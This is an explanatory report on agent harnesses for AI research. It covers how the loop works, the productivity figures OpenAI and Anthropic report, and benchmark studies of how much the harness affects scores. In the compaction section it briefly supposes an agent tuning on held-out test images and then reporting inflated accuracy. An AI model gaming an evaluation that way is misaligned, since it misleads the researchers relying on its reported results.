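# Internal and public agent harnesses for automated AI research

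## What is an agent harness, and what makes one internal or public?

An agent harness is the software that surrounds a large language model and lets it carry out long tasks. On its own, a language model takes in text, produces text and stops. It cannot open a file, run a program or recall an earlier session. The harness makes these things possible by sending the model its instructions, executing the actions it requests, returning the results and calling it again. The model and harness together make up an *agent*.

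Programmers were the first to use such agents widely. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic now also use them for AI research, and report large gains in productivity. Anyone can download or buy agents that look much the same. Whether those agents bring outsiders the same gains depends partly on what a harness contains and how much of a developer's working environment lies outside it.

"Harness" has no settled definition. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) distinguishes the "scaffolding" (the instructions, tool descriptions and formats that a model works from) from the "harness" (the code that runs the loop). It also notes a broader use, in which the harness is everything except the model. Companies tend to use the broader sense in their documentation. For example, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the harness as the layer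 that "provides the tools and manages the context the model sees". Many researchers call the same thing a "scaffold".

### One run, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants an agent to improve a small image classifier. A folder holds the training script, the data and a second script that measures accuracy on held-out images. The agent has eight hours and one graphics processor to raise that accuracy, and must then submit its best version. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles this sort of request. Most other harnesses follow the same basic pattern.

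Before calling the model, the harness assembles a prompt. The prompt contains a *system prompt* (standing instructions on how to work), a list of *tools* with a description of each, a note on which files the agent may change, and any project instructions the researcher has left in a file. The researcher's request comes last. The model responds with a request to use a tool, perhaps to run a command that prints the training script. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and calls the model again with the full prompt.

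The rest of the run repeats this cycle. The model finds that the script uses a constant learning rate, requests an edit, and then requests the command that launches training, which takes an hour. Some harnesses make the model wait until a command finishes, while others let it do something else while the command runs in the background. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Zechner (2025) explains that his own harness, Pi, makes the model wait because background processes bring complications. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to lose track of its background processes after the harness shortened the agent's history, and users had to kill the processes by hand, but this has since been fixed.

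A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, its *context window*, and a few hours of training logs will fill it, so harnesses shorten the history. When the history passes a set number of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. Engineers call this *compaction*, and it is the crudest part of *context management*. Claude Code's summaries keep the user's requests and the key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear. In the example, a warning in the first hour against tuning on the held-out images could be gone by the fifth. If the agent then tuned on those images, the accuracy it reported would be a poor measure of how well the model handles new ones.

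*Memory files* guard against this. Claude Code loads a file of project instructions, CLAUDE.md, in every session, along with up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of notes that the model has saved from earlier work. The main agent can also hand part of the job to a *subagent*, an additional agent with its own context window. The subagent could read twenty old training logs and send back a paragraph, without the logs entering the main agent's history.

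If the accuracy goes up, a well-designed harness or well-written prompt then calls for *checking steps*, such as running the measurement again, confirming that the script still works from a clean start, and having another model review the changes. The last part is the *stopping rule*, which sets when a run ends. In Codex, a run ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool. The model therefore determines when the job is done, and it may well submit after two of its eight hours. Builders can add further limits or goals, and some harnesses reject a submission until certain tests pass.

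Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, put the same anatomy formally. They write an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model (or several models) and H the harness, and they divide H into six parts:

- an observation interface, which turns raw signals such as terminal output into text that the model can use;
- a context manager, which determines what enters the prompt and when;
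- a control loop, which covers retries, delegation and stopping;
- an action interface, which turns the model's requests into executed commands;
- a store for files, plans and logs;
- a layer for verification and governance, which includes tests, permissions and rollback.

The division is less clean in running software. Memory, for example, draws on both the store and the context manager.

### From a bare loop to a full product

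The loop is older than any of these products. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between a written thought, an action such as a Wikipedia search, and an observation, which was the text returned by the search. A "finish" action ended the run and delivered the answer. The loop did not always improve accuracy. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia passages, Google's PaLM-540B model answered 27.4% correctly with ReAct, 25.7% with actions but no thoughts, and 29.4% with reasoning but no searches. On a fact-checking test, ReAct beat pure reasoning by 60.9% to 56.3%. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of ReAct's HotpotQA failures by hand and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, a category that includes runs in which the model got stuck repeating the same step.

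Models have improved so much since then that a very simple loop can work well. The core of mini-swe-agent, from the Princeton and Stanford team behind the coding benchmark SWE-bench, is only about 100 lines of Python. Its only tool is bash, the standard command line, and it adds each step to the history without ever compacting it. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from public Python projects. Its simplicity also makes it useful for comparing models. SWE-bench runs a separate leaderboard on which every model uses this harness, so that differences in score reflect the models.

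Pi gives the model four tools (read, write, edit and bash), and its system prompt and tool descriptions together take up fewer than 1,000 tokens. Its developer, Zechner, left out to-do lists, a planning mode and built-in subagents because he thinks they confuse the model or hide its work from the user. The model can still write a plan to a file.

Claude Code, a commercial product, adds many features to the loop. It saves a copy of each file before changing it, so the user can undo the edit. In one permission mode, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. It loads packaged instructions, or "skills", only when a task needs them, and an experimental feature lets several agents work as a team, each with its own context window. Zechner complains that he has no use for 80% of what it does. That is one programmer's taste, and he concedes that the benchmark run he offers in support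 of minimalism is a poor guide to everyday work. Still, many of these additions serve safety or convenience, and more features don't necessarily make for better research.

### From open code to closed systems

A *public harness* is one that anyone can download or buy. The most open ones, including OpenHands, OpenCode and Pi, publish all their code and work with models from many companies. These three are well known. In an audit of 246 open-source repositories, *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) counted 208,000 GitHub stars (roughly, bookmarks from users) for OpenCode, 106,000 for Pi and 88,000 for OpenHands. OpenCode's makers, who have an interest in the comparison, describe it as very similar to Claude Code in capability. All three are *independent harnesses* with respect to Claude or GPT, since the developers of those models did not make them.

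Commercial coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor form the next group. Claude Code and Codex are *native harnesses*, meaning the company that makes the harness also makes the model. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex, whereas lin-guanguo, in *Codex CLI Context Management Research*, lists Claude Code as closed source. When Codex uses OpenAI's models, however, the company's servers compact the conversation history and send back an encrypted item, which Bolin says "preserves the model's latent understanding" of the conversation. The public code doesn't show what that item contains. With other companies' models, according to lin-guanguo, Codex compacts the history on the user's side instead.

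Agent development kits offer the parts of a harness for reuse in other software. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* documents a kit that runs Claude Code's loop inside a customer's program, with settings for tools, permissions and spending limits. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes an open equivalent in four packages: the core agent, the tools, the workspaces where commands run, and a server for remote use. With such kits, a university group can build a research agent without writing its own loop.

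*Research harnesses* add a scientific routine to the loop, in which agents propose an experiment, run it, analyse the result and choose the next one. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are Claude agents that follow this routine for experiments on AI alignment. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) discusses a public example, autoresearch by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Developers can also release a harness they first built for their own use. The code then becomes public, but the computers and data it ran on generally stay internal.

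*Internal harnesses*, at the closed end, are those that a developer's staff use and outsiders cannot obtain in the same form. AI companies disclose little about theirs, but other organisations have explained why they keep such systems in-house. LMSYS (2026), a group that builds software for running language models, has kept its infer-forge system closed because the core components depend on internal repositories, infrastructure, workflows and safety controls, and would be of limited use elsewhere. It instead published its method for building the system, which other teams can give to a coding agent to build a version around their own systems. According to the documentation of Open SWE, an open-source framework for in-house coding agents, the payments company Stripe adapted the public harness Goose for its internal agent, the finance company Ramp built on OpenCode, and the cryptocurrency exchange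 Coinbase started from scratch.

A product with public code can still have internal connections, so the label "public" gives little information about what a particular user can do with it. OpenAI's staff use Codex, which the company also offers to customers, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that their use of it has risen steeply, most of all in research. Codex accepts additional tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. An employee's copy could therefore reach unpublished experiment records or a training cluster that a customer's copy of the same software could not.

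### What comes bundled with a harness

When a developer's researchers get more done with agents than outsiders do, the harness is only one possible explanation. The most obvious alternative is the model, since staff may have access to one that the company has not yet released. The model and harness are also not fully separate. Codex ships with different instructions for different models, and Zechner thinks models have probably had some training on their makers' harnesses.

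The *budget* covers both the tokens that the agent may use and the computing power for its experiments. Guo and colleagues count budget control as part of the harness. That is reasonable for the mechanism that enforces a limit, but not for the size of the limit, because the same software can run with a small budget or a very large one. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of model input and output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. An outsider who runs Codex on a twentieth of that sum learns little about whether OpenAI's internal harness is better.

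The *data and systems* a harness can reach also differ. Claude Code can run any command its user could run, so it has roughly the same access as the user. On a laptop that means a few projects, but inside an AI company it might include training code, past results and a queue for thousands of processors.

Finally, results depend on the *people* using the agent, who can interrupt a run and redirect it. A specialist who sees after ten minutes that an experiment is pointless saves the agent hours of work. Researchers at an AI developer are likely to know the subject and how the agent behaves unusually well, so a better result from such a team can't be confidently attributed to the harness unless the other ingredients are held fixed. The cleanest way to do this is a *same-model comparison*, an experiment that keeps the model and the tasks the same and changes only the harness. Even then, token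 use should be compared, since one harness may use several times as many tokens as another.

### How to read the scores

Every score for an agent is a joint score. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model working together. (The software that hands out the test tasks and grades the answers also goes by the name of harness, an *evaluation harness*, but it is a separate thing.)

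The usual measure is *pass@1*, the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt. Pass@k credits a task if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rises with k. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of solving each task scores 50% at pass@1 and 75% at pass@2. Comparing one system's pass@1 with another's pass@10 is therefore unfair. A rise from 40% to 50% is a gain of ten *percentage points* but a 25% increase in the number of tasks solved, and it is not always clear which figure a press release is reporting.

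An agent's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, so an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. The agent itself may finish much sooner.

*Elicitation* is the effort that testers put into prompts, tools, budgets and tuning to get a model's best performance. If a company spends weeks tuning its own harness but runs a rival's with default settings, the comparison reflects the difference in effort as much as the difference between the harnesses.

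Agents may also fail on a task they solved in an earlier run, so careful testers repeat each task and report a *confidence interval*, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks in one attempt each, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so another agent that solves 65 may be no better. The interval accounts only for chance, not for unequal test conditions, such as giving one agent twice the budget of the other.

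## What do AI developers report about research productivity inside their companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much their staff use agents and what the agents get done. Much of this work runs through Codex and Claude Code, which the companies also sell to the public, and nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves. Several of the figures measure activity rather than productivity, and none separates the effect of the harness from that of the model or the computing power.

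### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up the hours that agents run and dividing by eight. The ratio is therefore equivalent to 24.8 hours of runtime for each eight-hour human day, spread over several agents running at once (eWeek, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*). OpenAI didn't measure output here, so six hours that an agent spends on a hopeless approach count as much as six hours spent repairing a training run. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless took the figure to mean "more than three days of research output" for every day that humans work.

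Before June, the agents together ran for less time than the humans worked. By October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), they averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

In August, the median researcher's usage came to $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the 90th percentile was above $7,000. An average such as 3.1 agent-workdays is therefore probably raised considerably by a minority of very heavy users. By October, the median had risen to $2,400 and the 90th percentile to $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Emberson fitted a trend to the data for the research group Epoch AI and reported the result in the title of *Coding-agent use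 at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The dollar figures don't measure what the computing costs OpenAI, and they rise whenever researchers switch to a more expensive model, even for the same work.

### What OpenAI's agents get done

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The increase coincided with the spread of Codex. However, OpenAI notes that its available computing power also grew significantly over the period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. The count also doesn't distinguish well-chosen experiments from ones that researchers ran only because they had become easy to run.

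Some of the better evidence is indirect. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for getting technical help from other teams. As far as the company knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel staffed by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments also saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. Enthusiasm for agents seems unlikely to explain these declines, since people who still needed help would presumably still ask for it. The declines also fit staff reports that agents are especially good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. That work requires access to the infrastructure, which customers' agents don't have.

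OpenAI has also tried to measure agents' success directly. An AI classifier examined researchers' requests to agents, estimated how long each task would take a human, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The analysis excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty, but over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a human four to eight hours required at least one human intervention.

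OpenAI's November update counted only tasks that agents completed without intervention. Their share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI changed its method for this comparison, so the new rates don't continue the September series. It also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

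That second caution matters because success rates vary widely by type of work. EconoTimes reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but only 25% of requests to write inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A team that split its requests evenly between the two would see a 52% success rate. If it learned from experience and sent four monitoring jobs for every coding job, the rate would rise to 68% with the same agent. The team would waste less time on requests that fail, but the higher rate wouldn't mean that the model or the harness had improved.

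Based on its measurements, OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal from the previous autumn of building an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled person several days. The definition is loose because it includes no success rate, and "under human direction" allows a researcher to step in as often as necessary. In October, agents finished only about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, so most tasks of several days presumably still need human help. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and work with less supervision.

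OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary and expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind the individual metrics. It counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. A high figure for researchers could therefore partly reflect engineering work, which agents have been doing for longer.

### Anthropic's code and staff estimates

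Anthropic's best-known figures are for the share of its code that Claude writes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative, because Anthropic cannot attribute every line and because software generated some of the lines that it doesn't credit to Claude. But the share of code Claude writes is a poor guide to speed, because the company might move no faster if engineers spent all the time they saved on reviewing Claude's work.

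Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This figure was flat for the company's first four years, began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

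Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought that a person would have needed four years, but no company would have assigned an engineer to this for that long. The fixes are useful, but they are little evidence of how much faster Anthropic's planned research has become.

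In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams on how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than they would without any AI models. The poll covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question, and partly because METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

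The poll compares working with Mythos Preview to working without AI, so even accurate answers would not show how far Anthropic is ahead of outsiders. A university researcher using Claude Code with a publicly available model would also work faster than without AI. If that researcher worked three times as fast, a fourfold speedup at Anthropic would amount to a lead of only a third. The poll did not include a comparison group of researchers using public models.

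### Anthropic's tests of research skill

Anthropic has also measured how often its employees' Claude Code sessions succeed. A Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Comparing this rate with OpenAI's 35% doesn't show which company has the better agent, because OpenAI sorts tasks by how long they would take a person, Anthropic sorts them by how open-ended they are, and the judges differ. A judge from the same model family as the agent may also share its blind spots and miss the same errors.

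In one of these successful tasks, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. Much of the work of keeping research moving is this kind of diagnosis, although here Claude had a clear sign that the fix worked, because the jobs stopped crashing.

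Agents do even better when a goal comes with a score. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x. By April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, so the result does not mean that real training would run 52 times faster. The test also measures skill at improving a number, which is only one part of research. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers also designed their own experiments, although people chose the problem.

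To test research judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real Claude Code sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had taken what turned out to be a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

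Anthropic chose these moments because the human had gone wrong, so a win rate above half does not mean the model has better judgement than a researcher. When the company ran the test on 127 moments where the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A second opinion from Claude could therefore be valuable when a researcher is about to make a mistake, but researchers seldom know when that is, and following the model's advice every time would mean abandoning some good ideas.

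More recently, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's overall research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The index behind the estimate weights tasks by the human working time they represent and relies partly on ratings by Claude. It therefore estimates how much work people have handed over. Unlike OpenAI's figure, it does not measure a success rate, and it does not show how much time people spend supervising the work.

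### Why large gains on some tasks mean smaller gains overall

Even if Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code and its researchers produce four times as much, new models won't arrive four or eight times sooner, because the overall pace also depends on the steps that have not sped up. Computer scientists call this *Amdahl's law*, and Anthropic applies it to its own organisation.

The calculation is simple. Suppose that a project takes one unit of time and that agents make a share *p* of it run *s* times faster. The faster part now takes *p*/*s*, and the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The whole project therefore runs faster by a factor of

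1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If agents make 60% of research time run four times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.4 + 0.6/4), or about 1.8 times. Even if that 60% took no time at all, the overall speed-up would be only 2.5 times. After the fourfold speed-up, the work that agents can't help with takes about 73% of the remaining time, up from 40%, so better agents have less left to speed up.

Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and its employees come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Automated review helps a little. When Anthropic tested its Claude reviewer on past changes, the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

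OpenAI classified what its agents write using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January 2026, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. In interviews for its November report, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, they credited people with them. But they also said that Codex had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so agents may soon take over planning too.

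How much this matters depends on *p*, and Anthropic argues that *p* is high. It says that AI seldom advances through brilliant new ideas. Researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic says Claude is now good at much of that. On this view, setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If agents made the other 95% four times faster, the whole would run about 3.5 times faster. The formula also assumes that steps happen one after another, but a researcher with several agents can think about one project while others run. Writing code faster doesn't, however, shorten an experiment that needs a thousand processors for a week.

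Anthropic's 26% figure allows a rough check. If the work Claude led had taken people no time, and nothing else had sped up, the work as a whole would have gone 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, since supervision takes time.

OpenAI's November survey asked what respondents would give up for three months of access to frontier coding agents. The median respondent among 101 chose 40% of their team's headcount or, as an alternative, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, six people with agents would produce as much as ten without, or about 1.7 times as much per person. The implied gain is smaller if large teams lose some efficiency to coordination, as they usually do. The question was also hypothetical, so respondents did not have to make the trade.

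The only outside estimate is also closer to twofold than fourfold. According to The Rundown AI, METR found in November that Anthropic's results on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Agents are also better at clearly defined tasks than at research with vaguer goals, so progress on such research may be slower. The three estimates measure different things, so their rough agreement could be a coincidence. Still, they support a gain of around twofold more than one of four- or eightfold.

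### Which harnesses the staff use

The usual harness at OpenAI is Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, describes Codex use inside the company as "nearly universal", while adoption elsewhere is lower and more uneven. All of the researchers worked on the study as OpenAI staff or paid contractors. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that every number in the study comes from OpenAI.

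OpenAI reports that ChatGPT remained the default AI tool for work inside the company for the first few months after Codex became public. In June 2026, the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025, compared with 13 times as much for the median employee in a legal role.

The evidence is less complete for Anthropic. Its session success rates and test of research judgement draw on Claude Code, but the company does not name the harness behind several of its other figures.

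| Reported figure | Who or what judged it | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Usage records | "Coding agents", with no breakdown by product |
| OpenAI: record number of experiments per experimenter | Internal records | Increase correlated with Codex adoption |
| OpenAI: 46% success on two-to-four-hour tasks | OpenAI's own estimate | "Coding agents", with no breakdown by product |
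| Anthropic: over 80% of merged code | Software that attributes lines to Claude | Not named |
| Anthropic: about four times the output | 130 employees' own estimates | Not named |
| Anthropic: 76% success on open-ended tasks | A Claude model | Claude Code |
| Anthropic: better next step in 64% of cases | A Claude model that saw how the session ended | None for the suggestions; the moments came from Claude Code sessions |
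| Anthropic: code runs 52 times faster | A timed test with correctness checks | Not named |
| Anthropic: Claude led 26% of the work | Partly ratings by Claude | None named by The Rundown AI |

Product names also don't show whether staff used the same tools as customers. OpenAI's figures don't separate the Codex that customers download from any variant its staff may use. OpenAI also says its metrics miss some agent use because its researchers' tools change so quickly. Anthropic's charts mark a period when its staff had Mythos Preview before release, so some of its Claude Code sessions combined a publicly available product with a model unavailable to most people.

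OpenAI's spending figures show how hard it is to separate these influences afterwards. The company listed several possible reasons for the increase between September and October, including more activity, more expensive models, and changes to the models' behaviour and to the harnesses, but did not say how much each contributed. The blogger Willison (2026) noticed an earlier jump in the median researcher's daily use, from around $160 in July to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that the jump came from staff gaining access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra, but a new version of Codex released in the same weeks would have looked the same on the chart.

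People can also use the same product very differently. Johnston and colleagues found that just over a tenth of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point in a week. Over two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers reach at least four at once on an average day. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI includes subagents in its researchers' counts and many Codex users have no research to delegate. Even so, a customer with the same software as an OpenAI researcher would not necessarily work the same way or have enough experiments to keep four agents busy.

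## How much do scores change when only the harness changes?

Changing only the harness can move a model's score by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 50 percentage points, depending on the model, the tasks and the two harnesses. Unlike the AI developers' own figures, same-model comparisons can isolate the effect of the harness, at least on benchmarks. Most of these comparisons use coding tasks, and only a few use tasks close to AI research.

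### Studies that find large effects

The broadest data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project based at Princeton University that runs many agents on many benchmarks under common conditions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, costing about $40,000 in total. On two of the benchmarks, the team ran the same models in a harness specialised for the task and in their own "generalist" harness. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small subset of SWE-bench Verified.

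Some models scored far lower on SWE-bench Verified Mini when the harness changed, according to HAL results quoted in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with SWE-agent, a harness for editing code, but only 34% with the generalist harness. With the same switch, GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini lost nearly 48 points.

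HAL's generalist harness makes the model take every action by writing Python code, which seems to suit these tasks badly. Its general design alone doesn't explain such low scores, since the bare-bones mini-swe-agent scored far higher on the full SWE-bench Verified, although with a different model.

In August 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed HAL's data for 18 models. Their regression started with the benchmark and the cost of the run, which together explained about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the harness then improved the fit more than adding the model did. They measured success in log-odds, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a gain from 94% to 95% counts about five times as much as one from 50% to 51%.

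These results do not establish that harnesses generally matter more than models. Most of HAL's harnesses run on only one benchmark, and Gundlach and colleagues stress that many of their results depend on using the generalist harness as the baseline. Controlling for cost also removes part of each model's contribution, because the price of a run depends heavily on the model.

In the most extreme cases in the same analysis, a specialised harness reached the same accuracy as the generalist one for about a hundredth of the price. The price of a fixed level of AI performance typically falls about tenfold a year, so Gundlach and colleagues equate this with two years of progress. However, they draw one price curve per harness across all models, and the cheapest model at a given accuracy may differ between the two curves. Some of the hundredfold difference may therefore come from the models.

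*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled experiment, with five models in three harnesses. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 139 of these questions, with three attempts each. One harness was a ReAct loop like the one in section 1, another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a complete plan before it could use any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the ReAct loop and 84% with the three roles. GPT-5.5's scores on the same questions differed by only 6 points between its best and worst harnesses.

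The 28-point gap for Opus is probably an overestimate. It excludes many Claude runs that crashed because of an error in Anthropic's web tool, mostly in the two more structured harnesses. Counting those runs as wrong answers shrinks the gap to 14 points. Excluding them could inflate the structured harnesses' scores if crashes were more common on difficult questions.

The ReAct harness also had different tools from the two structured harnesses, which shared the same set. It had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. With Opus, both structured harnesses had almost the same estimated advantage over ReAct in Starace's statistical model, so much of the gap could come from the tools rather than from splitting up the work. Claude Haiku 4.5's results are better evidence that the organisation of the work matters. It answered 22.6% of the easier questions correctly when it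 had to plan first, well below its score with the three roles and the same tools.

*How good is your harness?* statistically analyzes scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. In this analysis, picking the best harness raises scores about as much as picking the best model, and some harnesses work better with some models than with others. Guo and colleagues also found that gaps between harnesses on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard were mostly much larger than the reported standard errors. They don't credit the harness alone, because the tasks still need a model that can plan, write code and debug.

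### Studies that find small effects

In contrast, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) found little effect on accuracy. It tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in the public harnesses Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 tasks from a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench Pro. For either model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. However, 8 points is just four tasks, so the experiment was too small to rule out moderate effects. Each harness also had a typical way of failing that was the same for both models. OpenCode runs, for example, tended to idle until they ran out of time.

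Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired or removed the faulty tasks in a benchmark of long software tasks, then ran three open-weight models on all 642 that remained. Each model ran in mini-swe-agent, Pi and OpenCode, for 5,778 runs in total. The choice of harness changed GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7. The score of the weakest model, Inkling, varied more, from 84.1% in Pi to 91.6% in OpenCode.

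Dan and colleagues also divided up the variance in whether a run succeeded. The task accounted for 32%, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Another 0.4% came from particular combinations of model and harness, and the remaining 65% was variation between runs that none of these factors explained.

The 0.3% share of variance understates the harness's importance, because most of the variance in a single pass-or-fail result comes from task difficulty and luck. The share is easier to interpret in percentage points. The overall success rate was about 94%, so the variance of one result is 0.94 × 0.06, or roughly 0.056. The harness's share of that (0.29%, before rounding) is 0.00016, and the square root is 0.013, so a typical harness was about 1.3 percentage points above or below the average. The same calculation gives 3.9 points for the model. The model therefore mattered about three times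 as much as the harness, although its share of the variance was about nine times as large.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. According to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scores 62.9% on Terminal-Bench 2 with the Terminus-2 harness and 74.7% with Terminus-KIRA. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes an automated search for better harnesses, and the best one it found scored 76.4% with the same model. That is 13.5 points above Terminus-2 but only 1.7 above Terminus-KIRA, a difference of fewer than two of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The search also optimised for this benchmark, so the improvement on new tasks might be smaller.

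In their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared a full harness with a deliberately weak baseline. The baseline didn't retry failed actions, shorten the history or check the model's work. The full harness did all of this, and could also return to an earlier state when a run went wrong. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the full harness raised GLM-5.1 from 52.5% to 65.5%, GPT-5.4 from 55% to 63.5%, and Kimi K2.6 from 52% to 60.5%. Changing the model within one harness moved the score by at most 5 points. By their measure, the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance in scores as the model.

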